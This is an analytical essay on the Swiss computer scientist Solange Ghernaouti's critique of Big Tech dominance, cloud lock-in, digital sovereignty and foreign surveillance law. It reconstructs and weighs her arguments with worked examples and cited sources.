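# Solange Ghernaouti on Big Tech power, surveillance and the exploitation of data

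## Who Solange Ghernaouti is and how she came to write about digital power

Solange Ghernaouti is a French-Swiss computer scientist and an honorary professor of the University of Lausanne, where she taught computer security for more than thirty years. She writes and lectures, mostly in French and often for a general audience, about the power of large technology companies. She mainly argues that a few firms, most of them American, now run the machines, software and data stores that other companies and public services depend on, and that these firms profit from the data people leave behind when using these systems. She sees this as a danger to personal freedom and to a country's ability to govern itself.

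Ghernaouti came to the subject from network engineering. Her arguments about democracy usually begin with a practical worry about a system that its users cannot check.

### From networks to power

Ghernaouti received her doctorate in computing and telecommunications from the University of Paris VI in 1986. A year later HEC Lausanne, the University of Lausanne's business school, appointed her as its first woman professor. Brocard (2017) reports in *A pioneer of cyberspace*, a profile in the research magazine *Horizons*, that she designed telecommunications networks before she turned to protecting them. Her books from the early 1990s are technical works on network standards, client-server computing and office telephony. By 1998 she was writing about the strategy and engineering of network security.

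She then turned to crime and law. In 2001 she co-founded a Lausanne degree programme on law, crime and the security of new technologies, shared between faculties. She also founded and still directs the Swiss Cybersecurity Advisory and Research Group. She wrote a cybersecurity guide for developing countries (first edition 2006) for the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and led the training and capacity-building strand of its cybersecurity agenda in 2007 and 2008.

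Ghernaouti's work turned philosophical with *Technocivilisation*, which she wrote with the philosopher René Berger. Catalogues date the book to 2010, but she dates it to 2011. According to the blurb reproduced by the bookseller Readzis, Berger and Ghernaouti look for the mythological foundations of digital technology, go back over its history from an aesthetic and philosophical angle, and ask whether technology is starting to meet metaphysical needs. In *Cybersecurity and data sovereignty* (2022), an interview with the Swiss cloud company Infomaniak, she said they had explored the idea that the digital transformation of society is not only a technical matter.

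*Cyber Power* followed in English in 2013, when she still signed as Ghernaouti-Hélie. It covers crimes against persons, assets and states, then conflict, war and power. The publisher, EPFL Press, advertised it with the idea that whoever can control and defend information and telecommunication infrastructure holds "real power". The chapter headings are about criminals and states, but a company that owns the infrastructure fits that description just as well. The blurb describes the book's approach as "non-political, non-partisan, and non-governmental", which may surprise readers of her later work.

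The subtitles of one short book roughly show how her focus shifted. *La cybercriminalité* (Ghernaouti-Hélie, 2009) introduced general readers to computer crime under the subtitle "the visible and the invisible". The fully updated second edition, *La cyber-criminalité* (Ghernaouti, 2017), was subtitled "the new weapons of power". This is weak evidence on its own, because publishers help choose subtitles. But also in 2017, Brocard described her concerns as running from online crime to the effect of computer conglomerates on private life, and reported that she was campaigning for a "Geneva Declaration of Cyberspace" to set out users' rights.

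### The public writing, and what sort of evidence it is

Since 2018 Ghernaouti has kept a blog on the website of *Le Temps*, a French-language Swiss daily. Her best-known posts include a June 2020 attack on SwissCovid, the Swiss contact-tracing app. She gives interviews to Swiss, French and Belgian broadcasters and writes essays for professional circles. One of these essays, *Au-delà de la cybersécurité, des défis civilisationnels*, starts from the observation that the main digital companies came out of the Covid-19 crisis stronger. She also writes fiction. The *Lettre des "Lundi de la cybersécurité" n° 89*, a newsletter from ARCSI, a French association of cipher and information-security reservists, mentions *Off*, a novel she wrote with Philippe Monnin and published in 2023, and announces another for March 2026. The same issue mentions the eighth edition of her cybersecurity textbook.

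Ghernaouti also has a conventional research record. The bibliography page *Solange Ghernaouti-Helie* lists at least 34 computer-science papers between 2003 and 2019, the last of them on trust in electronic medical records and on how organisations share information about threats. But she makes her case against the technology giants mainly in essays, interviews and talks, which seldom contain new measurements. The Infomaniak interview is one of the better documented. Its fourteen notes cite government notices, press articles, a study of lobbying by two campaign groups and a survey of Swiss companies by the investors' foundation Ethos, but no data that she collected. Infomaniak sells cloud services in competition with the firms she criticises in the interview, so it had a commercial reason to publish her answers, though that does not make them wrong.

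In October 2023, after Ghernaouti gave an online talk for ARCSI, a listener asked whether she had scientific sources for her claims. According to a student's report of the evening, *Compte-rendu du « Lundi de la cybersécurité » n°62* (Veron, 2023), she said that such sources exist and that other researchers share her ideas, but that funding for this kind of work is hard to find, partly because it often comes from the "hegemonic" companies themselves (her word for providers so dominant that customers have to accept their rules). She may well be right about the funding, but that explains a shortage of evidence without supplying any, so readers cannot use her answer to judge whether her claims about these companies are true. Her texts are best read as expert argument. She knows how the systems work and often points to documents that others can check, but her larger claims about society are her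 interpretation.

### Four terms

*GAFAM* stands for Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. A person can use all five in a morning by looking up a train on Google, reading the news on an iPhone, answering a friend on Facebook, ordering a kettle from Amazon and writing a letter in Word. Since Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta, Ghernaouti also writes GAMAM. In the 2022 interview she also named BATX, which stands for the Chinese companies Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, so her complaint is not only about the United States.

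The *cloud* is computing and storage that a customer rents in a provider's data centres instead of running it on its own machines. When a photograph taken on a phone appears on the owner's laptop, a copy has usually passed through such a centre. This is convenient for a family, but a ministry that keeps its files and email this way cannot work without the provider.

*Metadata* are data about a communication or an action, as distinct from its content. If a telephone company's record shows that a customer called a cancer clinic on four successive Mondays, most people would draw a conclusion from it, even without knowing what was said. Ghernaouti told Infomaniak that the large providers know how to exploit the data and metadata they capture. She said that they can do so because of the way digital technology works and the general terms of use that customers must accept to get the service.

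*Digital sovereignty* is the hardest of the four to define. In the 2022 interview, she defined sovereignty as, among other things, the ability to ensure compliance with laws in a given space. If a Swiss town stores its residents' tax files with an American provider, American law can oblige the provider to hand them over, even if the server is near Zurich. For Ghernaouti, the nationalities of the company that runs the service and the company that wrote the software therefore matter more than where the server is.

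Others in Switzerland use the word "sovereignty" differently. economiesuisse (2026), the country's main business federation, treats it as the ability to decide independently and manage one's risks, which requires technical expertise rather than isolation. The federation wants national infrastructure for the core functions of the state, but elsewhere it prefers a variety of suppliers, open standards and international cooperation, arguing that Switzerland needs technology from abroad. The two positions overlap, since Ghernaouti also wants expertise and also worries most about the public sector. They disagree about ordinary companies that rent services from Microsoft or Amazon. The federation can call such a company sovereign if it understands the risks and has alternatives, whereas Ghernaouti doubts that the alternatives survive for long once the company has adopted a provider's services. The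 government also discusses the word's meaning in a chapter of the Conseil fédéral's *Souveraineté numérique de la Suisse* (2025), a report that a member of parliament had requested three years earlier.

### Why a security specialist reaches political conclusions

Security engineers conventionally try to keep systems available when people need them, keep data intact, and let only authorised people read it. In *Cybersécurité & Intelligence artificielle*, the slides for her October 2023 talk, Ghernaouti sets these aims beside three layers of infrastructure: hardware, software and services, and the information itself. On the next slide she asks who really controls cybersecurity, and more specifically who has the computing power and who controls the collection of data. She lists the usual answers, encryption, code security and transparency, each with a question mark. Further on she calls digital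 products black boxes and asks who controls them from end to end, over their whole life.

A hospital illustrates this change of subject. While it runs its own servers, its engineers are responsible for all three properties. Once it rents a platform, the provider decides when to update the software, what to log and where to keep the copies. The engineers can still set passwords and encrypt some files, but they cannot read the provider's code, and if the platform goes down, the hospital has to turn patients away. The safety of the records now depends on the hospital's relations with another organisation.

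Pieced together from the 2022 interview and the 2023 talk, the argument runs roughly as follows. The numbering and the wording are a reconstruction.

1. Nobody can vouch for a system that they neither control nor are able to inspect.
2. Customers of the large platforms can do neither, because the code is proprietary and independent audits are close to impossible.
3. When such a platform fails, much of the harm falls on customers and on the people whose data they hold, although the provider made the decisions.
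4. A country that runs its essential services on these platforms has therefore handed part of its security to companies it does not govern, and whether to do so is a political choice.

She supports the second step mostly from professional experience. According to Veron, she acknowledged that encryption can still give users some control, and named closed code as the obstacle. For the third step, she had a recent example in the theft of genetic data from the testing company 23andMe, since customers can't replace their genome as they would a stolen password. She wanted suppliers to be responsible for the quality and reliability of their products instead of leaving the risk with users.

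In 2022 Ghernaouti questioned whether certification could make a cloud service trustworthy. She asked who sets the standard, who vouches for the certifier and who controls the controller, and told Infomaniak that the problem of confidence is "merely shifted, not resolved". That is true, but shifting it can still help a good deal. People board aircraft and take medicines they could not inspect themselves because somebody competent has done it for them, and the same might hold for a certified cloud. An inspector with legal powers and access to the code gives a hospital better grounds for trust than a sales brochure does, even if someone must in turn watch the inspector. Her objection therefore applies much more to labels that an industry awards itself than to public inspection.

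The power to inspect also doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the fault. One of her own examples from 2022 is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component that let attackers take remote control of systems. The component was open source, so anyone could have read its code. The example does show how a single weakness can reach many customers at once, since Amazon, Google and IBM all acknowledged that it affected some of their cloud services.

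The fourth step has a further difficulty, because Ghernaouti tends to treat two complaints as one. The first is that nobody outside can check these systems, and the second is that the companies answer to a foreign state. Choosing a Swiss provider changes which law applies and which court can enforce it, but if the provider's code is closed, customers can no more inspect it than they could an American provider's. Open software or outside audits would help with the first complaint but leave most of the second in place. To turn either complaint into a charge against GAFAM in particular, she also needs the premise that these companies' interests diverge from those of their customers. She raised this as a question in the 2022 interview, asking whether defending the interests of the multinationals is compatible with defending those of Switzerland or Europe.

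### Her position in 2026

In February 2026 she spoke to ARCSI again, this time about AI agents, programs that pursue a goal with some autonomy and call on other programs along the way. According to another student's account, *Compte rendu du Lundi de la cybersécurité du 16 février 2026* (Al Mohaize, 2026), she still asked the old security questions. Engineers have authentication and encryption for confidentiality, and redundancy (spare systems) for availability, she said, but nobody knows how to assure the integrity of an AI system that may have learned from corrupted data. A company that adopts such a system has no say in its design and so cannot control all its risks. Agents make this worse, in her view, because they are black boxes that interact with one another. Asked how to organise responsibility and traceability for them in practice, she replied that we do not know how to do this today.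 She blamed programmers less than managers, who decide how much autonomy an agent gets and how deeply to build it into the business.

She had grown more pessimistic about data protection. In 2022 she was encouraged by a series of initiatives in the Swiss parliament and called for a strong political decision. Four years later, according to Al Mohaize's summary, she said that the digital economy is built to exploit data rather than protect them, and that law alone cannot protect them because it yields to pressure from markets and from the push to innovate. She gave the example of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection regulation, which she expected a reform then under way to weaken. She suggested that the battle was already lost, but she did not quite speak as if she believed it, since later that evening she told a questioner that the aim was to take back control and end the dependence.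 When someone asked whether AI needs a regulatory authority, she said that it does, but that this will not work for now because the suppliers have appointed themselves as regulators.

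## How a few firms gain economic, informational and political power

Ghernaouti uses the word "power" broadly. In *Cyberpouvoir crime et châtiment* (2021), the slides for an earlier ARCSI talk, she asks how "cyberpower" appears and who holds it. Near the end, she puts "Big Tech" on the same slide as a list of powers (political, economic, legal, of the market, of civil society) without explaining how they connect. This section reconstructs her argument by separating economic, informational and political power, which makes it easier to follow and test.

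*Economic power* is the ability to set prices and terms that others have to accept. In Polytechnique Insights' *Have digital giants taken control?* (2025), Joëlle Toledano, an economist at Université Paris Dauphine, gave the example of Amazon's marketplace. Amazon writes the rules and uses algorithms to determine what access other traders get. Some traders earn so much there that they feel obliged to buy Amazon's advertising or logistics.

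*Informational power* comes from holding data and knowledge that others lack. A search company knows what millions of people looked for yesterday, and its competitors don't. Expertise counts as well. Toledano put the research and development budget of the GAFAM at 200 billion dollars, almost all of it for digital technology, while France spends 60 billion euros on all research, public and private. She also cited a Stanford report finding that about 70% of people with doctorates in AI go into the private sector and 20% into universities. Ten years earlier, 40% went to each.

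*Political power* is the ability to shape what a state can decide. In 2021 the Australian government wanted Google and Facebook to pay the country's press more. Facebook responded by blocking news for its Australian users. The block also cut them off from government pages that ministries relied on to share information on matters such as emergency relief. Australia still passed its law, but only after changes that made it more acceptable to the two companies.

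Size alone is a poor measure of economic, informational or political power. Ghernaouti discussed the five companies on Swiss television in February 2018. Their combined market value exceeded Germany's GDP, according to the caption in *GAFAM* (2018) from Avis d'experts, an archive of academics' broadcasts. That compares what the companies were worth with what a country produces in one year, and it doesn't show whether a customer can refuse a price.

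### The argument in four steps

Ghernaouti gave her fullest account of how these powers grow in the 2022 interview with Infomaniak. The firm, a competitor of the companies she criticises, calls itself a whistle-blower in the dispute over the Swiss government's cloud contract, which she discusses at length. It also chose the questions. Reduced to premises, her account runs like this (the wording and order are a reconstruction):

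1. The large providers are so much stronger than their customers that they set the rules and the customers accept them.
2. Once a customer has adopted a provider's services, leaving is very expensive or technically impossible.
3. Dependent customers go on supplying money and data, with which the provider builds new services, AI included, and these deepen the dependence.
4. A state that runs its essential functions on such services loses control of those functions.

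She concludes that a country which buys its digital infrastructure from these companies adds to its own "cyber-inferiority" and to their supremacy.

### Terms that customers do not negotiate

Contract law gives the first premise some support. In du Pasquier's *Technologies émergentes* (2024), a collection of essays on technology and democracy, Sylvain Métille, a legal scholar at the University of Lausanne, argues that the computing industry excludes liability to an extent that would be inconceivable in other industries. Ordinary goods carry a legal guarantee that lasts for years, but software usually comes with a guarantee of a few days, even if it is expensive and made to order. After that, customers must pay for a separate maintenance contract to have errors corrected. Suppliers of free online services sometimes limit their liability to a few francs, and customers who pay for a licence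 get little more protection.

Customers do sign the terms suppliers set, but those terms alone don't show that Microsoft or Amazon is hegemonic in Ghernaouti's sense. Métille is describing a whole industry, including firms that write a program for a single client, and few of those are giants. Even a small supplier can impose harsh terms if its competitors do the same. Ghernaouti's premise also fits households, which can only click "accept", better than national governments, which write tenders, make suppliers compete for them, and so have real bargaining power at least until they sign.

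A simpler explanation for the giants' success is that they offer a better product. Toledano warned against an entirely negative view of them, arguing that their profits show people needed what they sold. Ghernaouti partly agrees. She told Infomaniak that the giants offer a wide range of user-friendly, immediately available services, often at an unbeatable opening price. But she argues that buyers misjudge the cost, because the first offer leaves out migration and extra security services that later prove essential.

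Her case on security is weaker. She points to flaws in Microsoft's products, citing a notice about Exchange, its mail server. The widely exploited Exchange flaws of 2021 affected servers that customers ran on their own premises, but not Microsoft's hosted version. An office that had moved its mail to Microsoft's cloud was therefore safer that year than one that had kept control of its own server. She doesn't compare the security records of large and small providers, which she would need to do to show that large ones are less secure.

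### What leaving costs

Lock-in is the best-developed part of her argument, and an invented example shows how it works. A public office pays its cloud provider 1 million francs a year. A rival offers an equivalent service for 0.8 million a year, but the office would have to spend a one-time 2 million on moving its data, adapting its programs and retraining its staff. Over five years, staying would cost 5 million and switching would cost 6 million (4 million in fees plus 2 million for the move), so the office stays even though the rival charges a fifth less.

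The provider can do the same sum. The most it can charge before leaving pays is

highest price = rival's yearly price + (cost of moving ÷ number of years)

which comes to 0.8 + 2/5, or 1.2 million francs a year. It can raise its price by 20% and keep a customer who was already paying more than the market rate.

Lock-in is a matter of degree, and it depends partly on how far ahead the customer plans. If the office plans over ten years instead of five, the limit in the formula falls to 1.0 million, and at the present price the office can leave without losing anything. Halving the cost of the move has the same effect.

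Ghernaouti adds that the giants can cut their prices to win a tender and raise them once the customer is captive. Suppose the service in the example costs any provider 0.8 million a year to run. A giant charges 0.5 million a year for the first five years and loses 1.5 million. It then charges 1.2 million a year for the next five and gains 2 million, which leaves it with a profit of 0.5 million over the decade. A small competitor may not have the reserves to survive the early losses. But this tactic depends on a buyer who looks only at the first contract, because one who saw the increase coming could insist on a price cap before signing.

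She gives the example of Microsoft Office 365, which most of the public sector uses, and cites press reports of price rises. These fit her account, but prices also rise in markets where customers can leave easily. Examples of customers who wanted to leave after the increase but couldn't would be better evidence. She names none and gives no figures for what a migration costs, so her claim that cloud choices are irreversible in practice goes further than her evidence. The claim that they are expensive to reverse is easier to defend and is enough for most of what follows.

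The cost of switching doesn't depend on the provider's nationality. An office that pays 2 million to move to a Swiss company would face the same cost to leave again, so the Swiss company could raise its prices too. Toledano thought a French firm with similar power, under the same rules, would very likely pursue the same objectives. Ghernaouti told Infomaniak that she objects to operators that are both hegemonic and non-European. Lock-in explains her objection to hegemony, but not why it matters that the operators are non-European. For that, she relies mainly on foreign laws that let a state demand data held abroad, and on the jobs and skills that local spending would support.

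### How dependence pays for the next service

Ghernaouti describes what happens next as a vicious circle. Customers give power to the dominant operators because they have been persuaded that they can't do without their services. They hand over their data with no guarantee about how it will be used, buy more services and become more dependent. On one of the last slides of her 2021 talk, Ghernaouti summed this up with a play on the title of Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, naming dependence as both the crime and the punishment.

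Economists describe a similar process. Toledano pointed out that a platform has high fixed costs but spends relatively little to grow. Each new user makes the service more attractive to others and the advertising more valuable, and users' data improve the algorithms. The result is a monopoly that is hard to escape. In search and social media, both money and data drive this growth.

The role of data in Ghernaouti's argument is less certain for cloud computing. She said that providers "feed off" their customers' digital activities, but she offered no evidence that a cloud company trains its products on the files a ministry stores with it. Still, a provider with thousands of captive customers has a steady income to invest, and that is enough to sustain the cycle she describes even if the provider never opens their files.

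According to Veron, who reported on her October 2023 talk, she also called the fees a kind of rent users pay to access their own data. *Cybersécurité & Intelligence artificielle*, her slides for that evening, include the word "technofeudalism", the idea that platform owners now live off tribute as feudal lords did. The writer Evgeny Morozov rejects that comparison. According to Contretemps' *Où le numérique nous emmène-t-il ?*, a reply to him, he argues that the giants compete fiercely, cut their prices for AI services, and earn their income simply by selling other firms the digital machinery they need. He seems right about ordinary storage fees, which pay for disks, electricity and engineers. In the invented example, a customer who pays 0.8 million is buying a service. Only the extra 0.4 million, which the provider can charge because moving is expensive, resembles tribute, and that is enough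 for Ghernaouti's argument.

AI is the latest stage of this cycle. According to Veron's report, Ghernaouti says that the dominant companies took an early lead in mass data collection, which raises questions about how they use the data to build AI. In her slides, she also asks who controls the "force de frappe" (strike force) of computing power. Morozov notes that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Amazon planned to spend 320 billion dollars on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Few newcomers can match that spending, which strengthens her point. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, likewise writes in *Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial* (2026) that AI is giving large companies unprecedented power over states.

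A lead in data did not guarantee a lead in AI, however. OpenAI, which isn't one of the five, moved ahead in generative AI with ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google had to catch up. Google's older markets have been harder to take. In 2025 Toledano described OpenAI and its competitors as trying to take Google's place, but said that Google and Meta still dominated in usage and advertising. OpenAI's success counts against any claim that the same companies always win. It counts less against the claim that new companies depend on the giants, because OpenAI grew with Microsoft's money and on Microsoft's computers.

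Ghernaouti has said more about control of AI than about market concentration in it. In February 2026 she told ARCSI that a company adopting an AI system has no say in its design, applying her premise about imposed terms to a new product. When a listener asked in 2023 how to keep data confidential while using generative AI, she proposed developing one's own open-source models and keeping the data on one's own machines. She added that not every organisation has the skills to do this.

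### The federal cloud contract of 2021

In 2021 the Swiss federal government chose five suppliers for its "Public Clouds Confederation" project. Ghernaouti dates the choice to the spring, and Avis d'experts records that she was commenting on it for a Swiss broadcaster by 30 June. She quotes the Federal Chancellery's notice of 10 November, which names four American companies, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle, and the Chinese company Alibaba. The contracts went to local subsidiaries such as Microsoft Suisse Sàrl, but this did not reassure her because the parent companies are subject to foreign law.

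Her main complaint concerns the tender. She said a public buyer should not set conditions that only American or Chinese multinationals can meet unless specific needs justify them. She asked whether the federal government had followed this principle and who had approved the requirements. She did not list the criteria or say which of them excluded Swiss firms, so her question remains open. Answering it would mean checking each requirement against what federal offices needed. If an office needed more computing capacity than any Swiss company could offer, the condition was fair, even though it decided the result in advance.

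She also called it "nonsense" to justify an American or Chinese cloud by its price, because a dependent customer later pays whatever the provider asks. The worked example supports her on the cost of switching providers. But the government gave itself some protection by choosing five suppliers, since an office that is unhappy with Oracle can at least send its next project to IBM. That helps less with systems already running, each of which still sits with one provider, and it does nothing to reduce dependence on foreign companies as a group. Google is not among the five, so a company's size did not guarantee its selection.

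In the interview, Ghernaouti suggested two reasons why officials choose the biggest companies. Some, she said, do it to "cover themselves" if something goes wrong. This is plausible, because a Microsoft failure affects so many customers that nobody blames the official who chose the company, while an official who picked a small firm in Lausanne would have to defend the choice. Others, she thought, wrongly believe that handing their computing to experts also hands over their responsibility. She quoted no official who admitted to either motive, and Infomaniak published no reply from the Chancellery beside the interview. A careful buyer might also choose the same companies because they were more reliable. We would need cases where a smaller supplier was just as good but was still rejected to distinguish caution from self-protection.

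Her other explanation is lobbying. She cited a 2021 study of technology companies' lobbying by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, and suggested looking at the sponsors' logos at conferences to see whose interests the organisers defend. The study is about Brussels, however, so it is weak evidence about a purchase in Bern. In 2023 she described a slower kind of influence, in which large companies give schools and universities free equipment and services, and young people grow up with habits that suit the donor. In her 2021 essay for CyberCercle, Ghernaouti had already argued that the platform model developed by the GAFAM makes it harder to imagine any other digital future. If she is right, the companies do not need to lobby for a particular contract, because the people who write the tender already assume that computing services will be rented from Microsoft.

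Since then the debate has moved in her direction, as the government's 2025 report on digital sovereignty suggests. French politicians are also debating the issue. At an Assemblée nationale hearing in April 2026, Bernard Benhamou, a long-standing advocate of digital sovereignty, said it was a failure that France and Europe still depended massively on technology from elsewhere after so many speeches.

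### How much a dependent state can still decide

The history of Google in France is a good test of the fourth premise, which is the most ambitious. Charles Thibout, a political scientist who wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject, told Polytechnique Insights that power never lies wholly with one institution and always results from negotiation. French industries attacked Google from 2003, and in 2005 President Jacques Chirac tried to launch European projects to compete with it, without success. From about 2010 politicians began to court the company, because being seen with it made them look able to influence the world. Google hired former senior civil servants. When this had limited effect, it built alliances with French businesses, and in 2013 it won a seat on the board of the Paris section of MEDEF, the main employers' federation.

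This is better evidence of corporate influence than anything Ghernaouti cites, but the politicians in it are hardly victims, since they also wanted something from Google. They also kept the power to act against the company. In 2016 investigators searched its Paris offices in a tax case, and employees felt attacked. The French tax authorities have also used Google's technology in their own work, so a state can evidently depend on a company and still investigate it.

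European regulators have kept some of this power too. They have fined several of the giants, and in September 2023 the European Commission named six companies as "gatekeepers", firms powerful enough to face special obligations under the EU's Digital Markets Act. Métille lists them as the parent companies of Google, Facebook and TikTok, together with Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. Veron reports Ghernaouti's view that the problem persists despite European rules because people keep giving their data, including health data, to the same companies. She has a point, since fining a company for what it did years ago doesn't help a ministry that wants to leave it find another supplier.

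Thibout and Ghernaouti disagree less than they first seem to. Thibout accepts that the web giants inevitably carry more weight in these negotiations today. How well anyone negotiates depends on what they can do if the talks fail. Whatever its legal powers, a government that could move its services elsewhere within a year can risk a quarrel with its provider more readily than one that would need ten years. "Loses control" is therefore too strong, because a dependent state keeps the right to decide. But some of its decisions have worse consequences, as Australia found when it took on Facebook and its own ministries lost their means of reaching the public.

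## How data collection and surveillance threaten freedom and self-government

A country that depends on a few providers pays more and negotiates from a weaker position, and Ghernaouti believes it also becomes less free. She argues that individuals lose the ability to decide for themselves and the public loses the ability to enforce its own laws. Both arguments begin with surveillance, in which firms or states systematically observe people through the data they leave behind.

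### Four practices that her texts join

In a single line of her 2023 slides, Ghernaouti describes the platforms as a machine for gathering intelligence and for imposing and controlling behaviour. In the 2022 interview, she moves within a few sentences from espionage to the providers' profits and their terms of use. She conflates four practices that involve different people and put different freedoms at risk.

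| Practice | Who acts | What they learn | Freedom at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture under imposed terms | The provider | Searches, contacts, places and times | Refusing observation without losing the service |
| Commercial exploitation | The provider and its business customers | Likely interests, income or state of health | Having a say in how others use one's information |
| Access by a foreign state | Police or intelligence agencies, through the provider | Messages, files and metadata of the people they target | Confidential communication under the protection of one's own courts |
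| Influence | Advertisers, political campaigns and platforms | Which messages get a response from whom | Making up one's own mind |

A hypothetical teacher in Geneva has a free email account. The provider records that she wrote to a divorce lawyer late on Tuesday (capture) and sells a removal firm access to people who may soon move house (exploitation). An American agency investigating one of her correspondents obtains her messages (foreign access). Before an election, a political party shows her an advertisement about rents that it wrote for people in her situation (influence).

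She can escape some of these practices without escaping the others. If she pays the same company for an account without advertising, it may stop exploiting her data, but the American agency has as much power as before. If she switches to a Swiss provider funded by advertising, she could escape the agency's power but still have her data exploited. Evidence of one practice is therefore not evidence of another, and Ghernaouti's two arguments draw on different rows of the table.

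### From profiling to lost decisions

In April 2018 the Belgian broadcaster RTBF published an interview with Ghernaouti under a headline saying that the individual is dispossessed of the capacity to make decisions. Her interview of 2022 and slides of 2023 suggest how she might reach that conclusion. The steps below are a reconstruction:

1. People can hardly work, learn or keep in touch without services that capture data about them.
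2. Providers use the data to work out what people are like, while those people cannot see how the algorithms work.
3. Providers and their customers use this knowledge to steer what people do.
4. Someone whom others steer unawares no longer decides freely.

The second step rests on a contrast in her slides between transparent human beings and opaque algorithms. The third rests on her statement to Infomaniak that digital technologies substantially change our behaviour and habits. That is true, but cars and television also changed them. To show that profiling takes decisions away from people, she would need evidence that knowing a person makes it much easier to change that person's mind.

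Recent experiments give mixed support to the idea that personal data makes persuasion more effective. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either another person or the AI model GPT-4. When the model had a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the cases where the two differed. Without those facts it had no clear advantage. In a study in *Science* the same year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and more than 700 political issues. Tailoring the argument to the listener added little. Training a model to persuade increased its effect much more, by as much as 51%, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

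The larger study supports Ghernaouti's worry about influence but weakens the link between that influence and data collection. If a model can persuade people it knows nothing about, strict limits on profiling would leave much of that power intact. Both experiments measured opinions after a short exchange, so neither settles the question. A platform that chooses what someone reads every day for ten years might have effects that a single conversation can't show.

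A voter who changes her mind after hearing a good argument has been influenced, but she has still made the decision herself. Her freedom is in more danger when the argument is false, or when she can't tell who is trying to persuade her and why. The loss of accuracy that Hackenburg and colleagues found is therefore more worrying for freedom than the size of the effect.

Ghernaouti also hints in her slides at a version of the argument that doesn't depend on profiling. She asks whether AI is a process of confiscation that takes away people's speech and their capacity to create, decide and act. She also describes AI as a single source that answers in real time and has the status of an authority. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote and accepts the answer has handed over a decision, even if the chatbot has no information about them. She poses this as a question and offers no data, but it may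 be the better argument because it depends on how much people trust the machine rather than on how much information it has about them.

The profiling argument resembles the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism. Amnesty International's *Le capitalisme de surveillance* (2021) summarises her view that surveillance capitalism is a new stage of capitalism that turns personal data into products for sale. In Zuboff's account, companies sell predictions of what people will do, and make those predictions more reliable by nudging people towards the predicted behaviour. She wants a legal right guaranteeing each person sovereignty over their own experience. Ghernaouti speaks more often of national sovereignty, and gives more attention to foreign states and to who owns the infrastructure.

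In *Détruire le capitalisme de surveillance*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2020) objects that Zuboff too readily accepts the companies' claims about their power to persuade. They sell advertising, so they have an incentive to exaggerate how well it works. Doctorow sees monopoly as the main danger. His objection also applies to Ghernaouti's argument about profiling, though he would disagree less with her point about dependence on dominant providers.

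### Why the provider matters more than the server

Ghernaouti's argument about self-government, as reconstructed from the 2022 interview, starts from the idea that a people governs itself partly by making laws and having them obeyed on its territory. Swiss law, for example, protects medical secrecy. But if a clinic in Basel keeps its files with a company that a foreign state can command, that state can obtain them under its own rules, without any Swiss authority agreeing or even knowing. Swiss voters can still pass laws on medical secrecy, but they can't be sure of enforcing them for those files. This argument would hold even if targeted advertising did not work. Ghernaouti also asked how an ordinary citizen is to manage if the government cannot control its own data.

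She named three American laws that reach data in Switzerland: the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, the PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the CLOUD Act of 2018. FISA and the CLOUD Act matter most to her argument today, and they work differently.

The CLOUD Act is a tool for criminal investigations. American investigators obtain an order and serve it on a provider, which must hand over data it possesses or controls, wherever it is stored. The older route is a request for legal assistance, which a Swiss authority examines before any evidence leaves the country. An order served directly on the company bypasses that authority.

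This is the legal basis for Ghernaouti's view that nationality matters more than location. She told Infomaniak that a Swiss server creates an "unfounded feeling of security", and that using a Swiss company as an intermediary for an American platform does not solve the problem. She is right about location, but nationality is only an approximate test. The legal test is whether American courts have power over the company and whether the company can get at the data. A Swiss provider with a large business in the United States may fall under the act, while an American firm that only sells a program for the clinic's own server has no files to hand over.

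Section 702 of FISA, an intelligence law, lets American agencies compel American providers to help collect the communications of foreigners overseas, without a separate warrant for each person. Unlike the CLOUD Act, it has an expiry date. An act of the US Congress (2026) moved that date from 30 April to 12 June 2026, after a House vote of 261 to 111, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported that attempts at another short extension then failed amid opposition from both parties. The power lapsed, and in mid-July Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found lawmakers in no hurry to restore it.

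The lapse doesn't necessarily end the collection at once, because American law lets surveillance that the special intelligence court has already approved continue until the approval runs out. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) described a debate over what a lapse means in practice. Much of the American dispute is about surveillance of Americans. Goitein (2026), in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained*, calls for reform because the law has allowed the government to spy on them, but a reform that met this complaint might do nothing for patients in Basel.

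The companies reply that the CLOUD Act is much narrower than its critics suggest. A Microsoft representative told a hearing of the French Assemblée nationale that American authorities need a judge to approve any request for content, and probable cause to believe that the data contain evidence of a specific serious crime. The representative also said that Microsoft systematically contests requests for its customers' data. Swisscom's *Digital Sovereignty* also describes requests for data in Switzerland as rare and confined to concrete suspicions of crime. Swisscom sells Swiss cloud services and could profit from alarm about American ones, so its view carries some weight.

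These replies are a good answer to the fear that the CLOUD Act permits mass surveillance, but a weaker answer to Ghernaouti, for two reasons. First, Microsoft's assurance about judges and probable cause concerns content, and American investigators can obtain some metadata on a lower standard. Second, the judge is American, and even if the procedure is fair, Swiss voters did not choose it and Swiss courts do not supervise it. Switzerland could try to negotiate its own rules, and a Swiss federal administration report examines a possible agreement with the United States under the act. One risk it considers is that such an agreement might endanger the European Union's recognition of Swiss data protection as adequate.

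### Encryption with the customer's own keys

The Basel clinic could limit foreign access without changing provider by encrypting its files on its own machines and keeping the only key. The provider would then store only scrambled data, and if an American order forced it to hand over the files, nobody at the company could read them. Microsoft told the French hearing that it does not hand over its customers' encryption keys, but a clinic that alone holds its key doesn't have to rely on that assurance.

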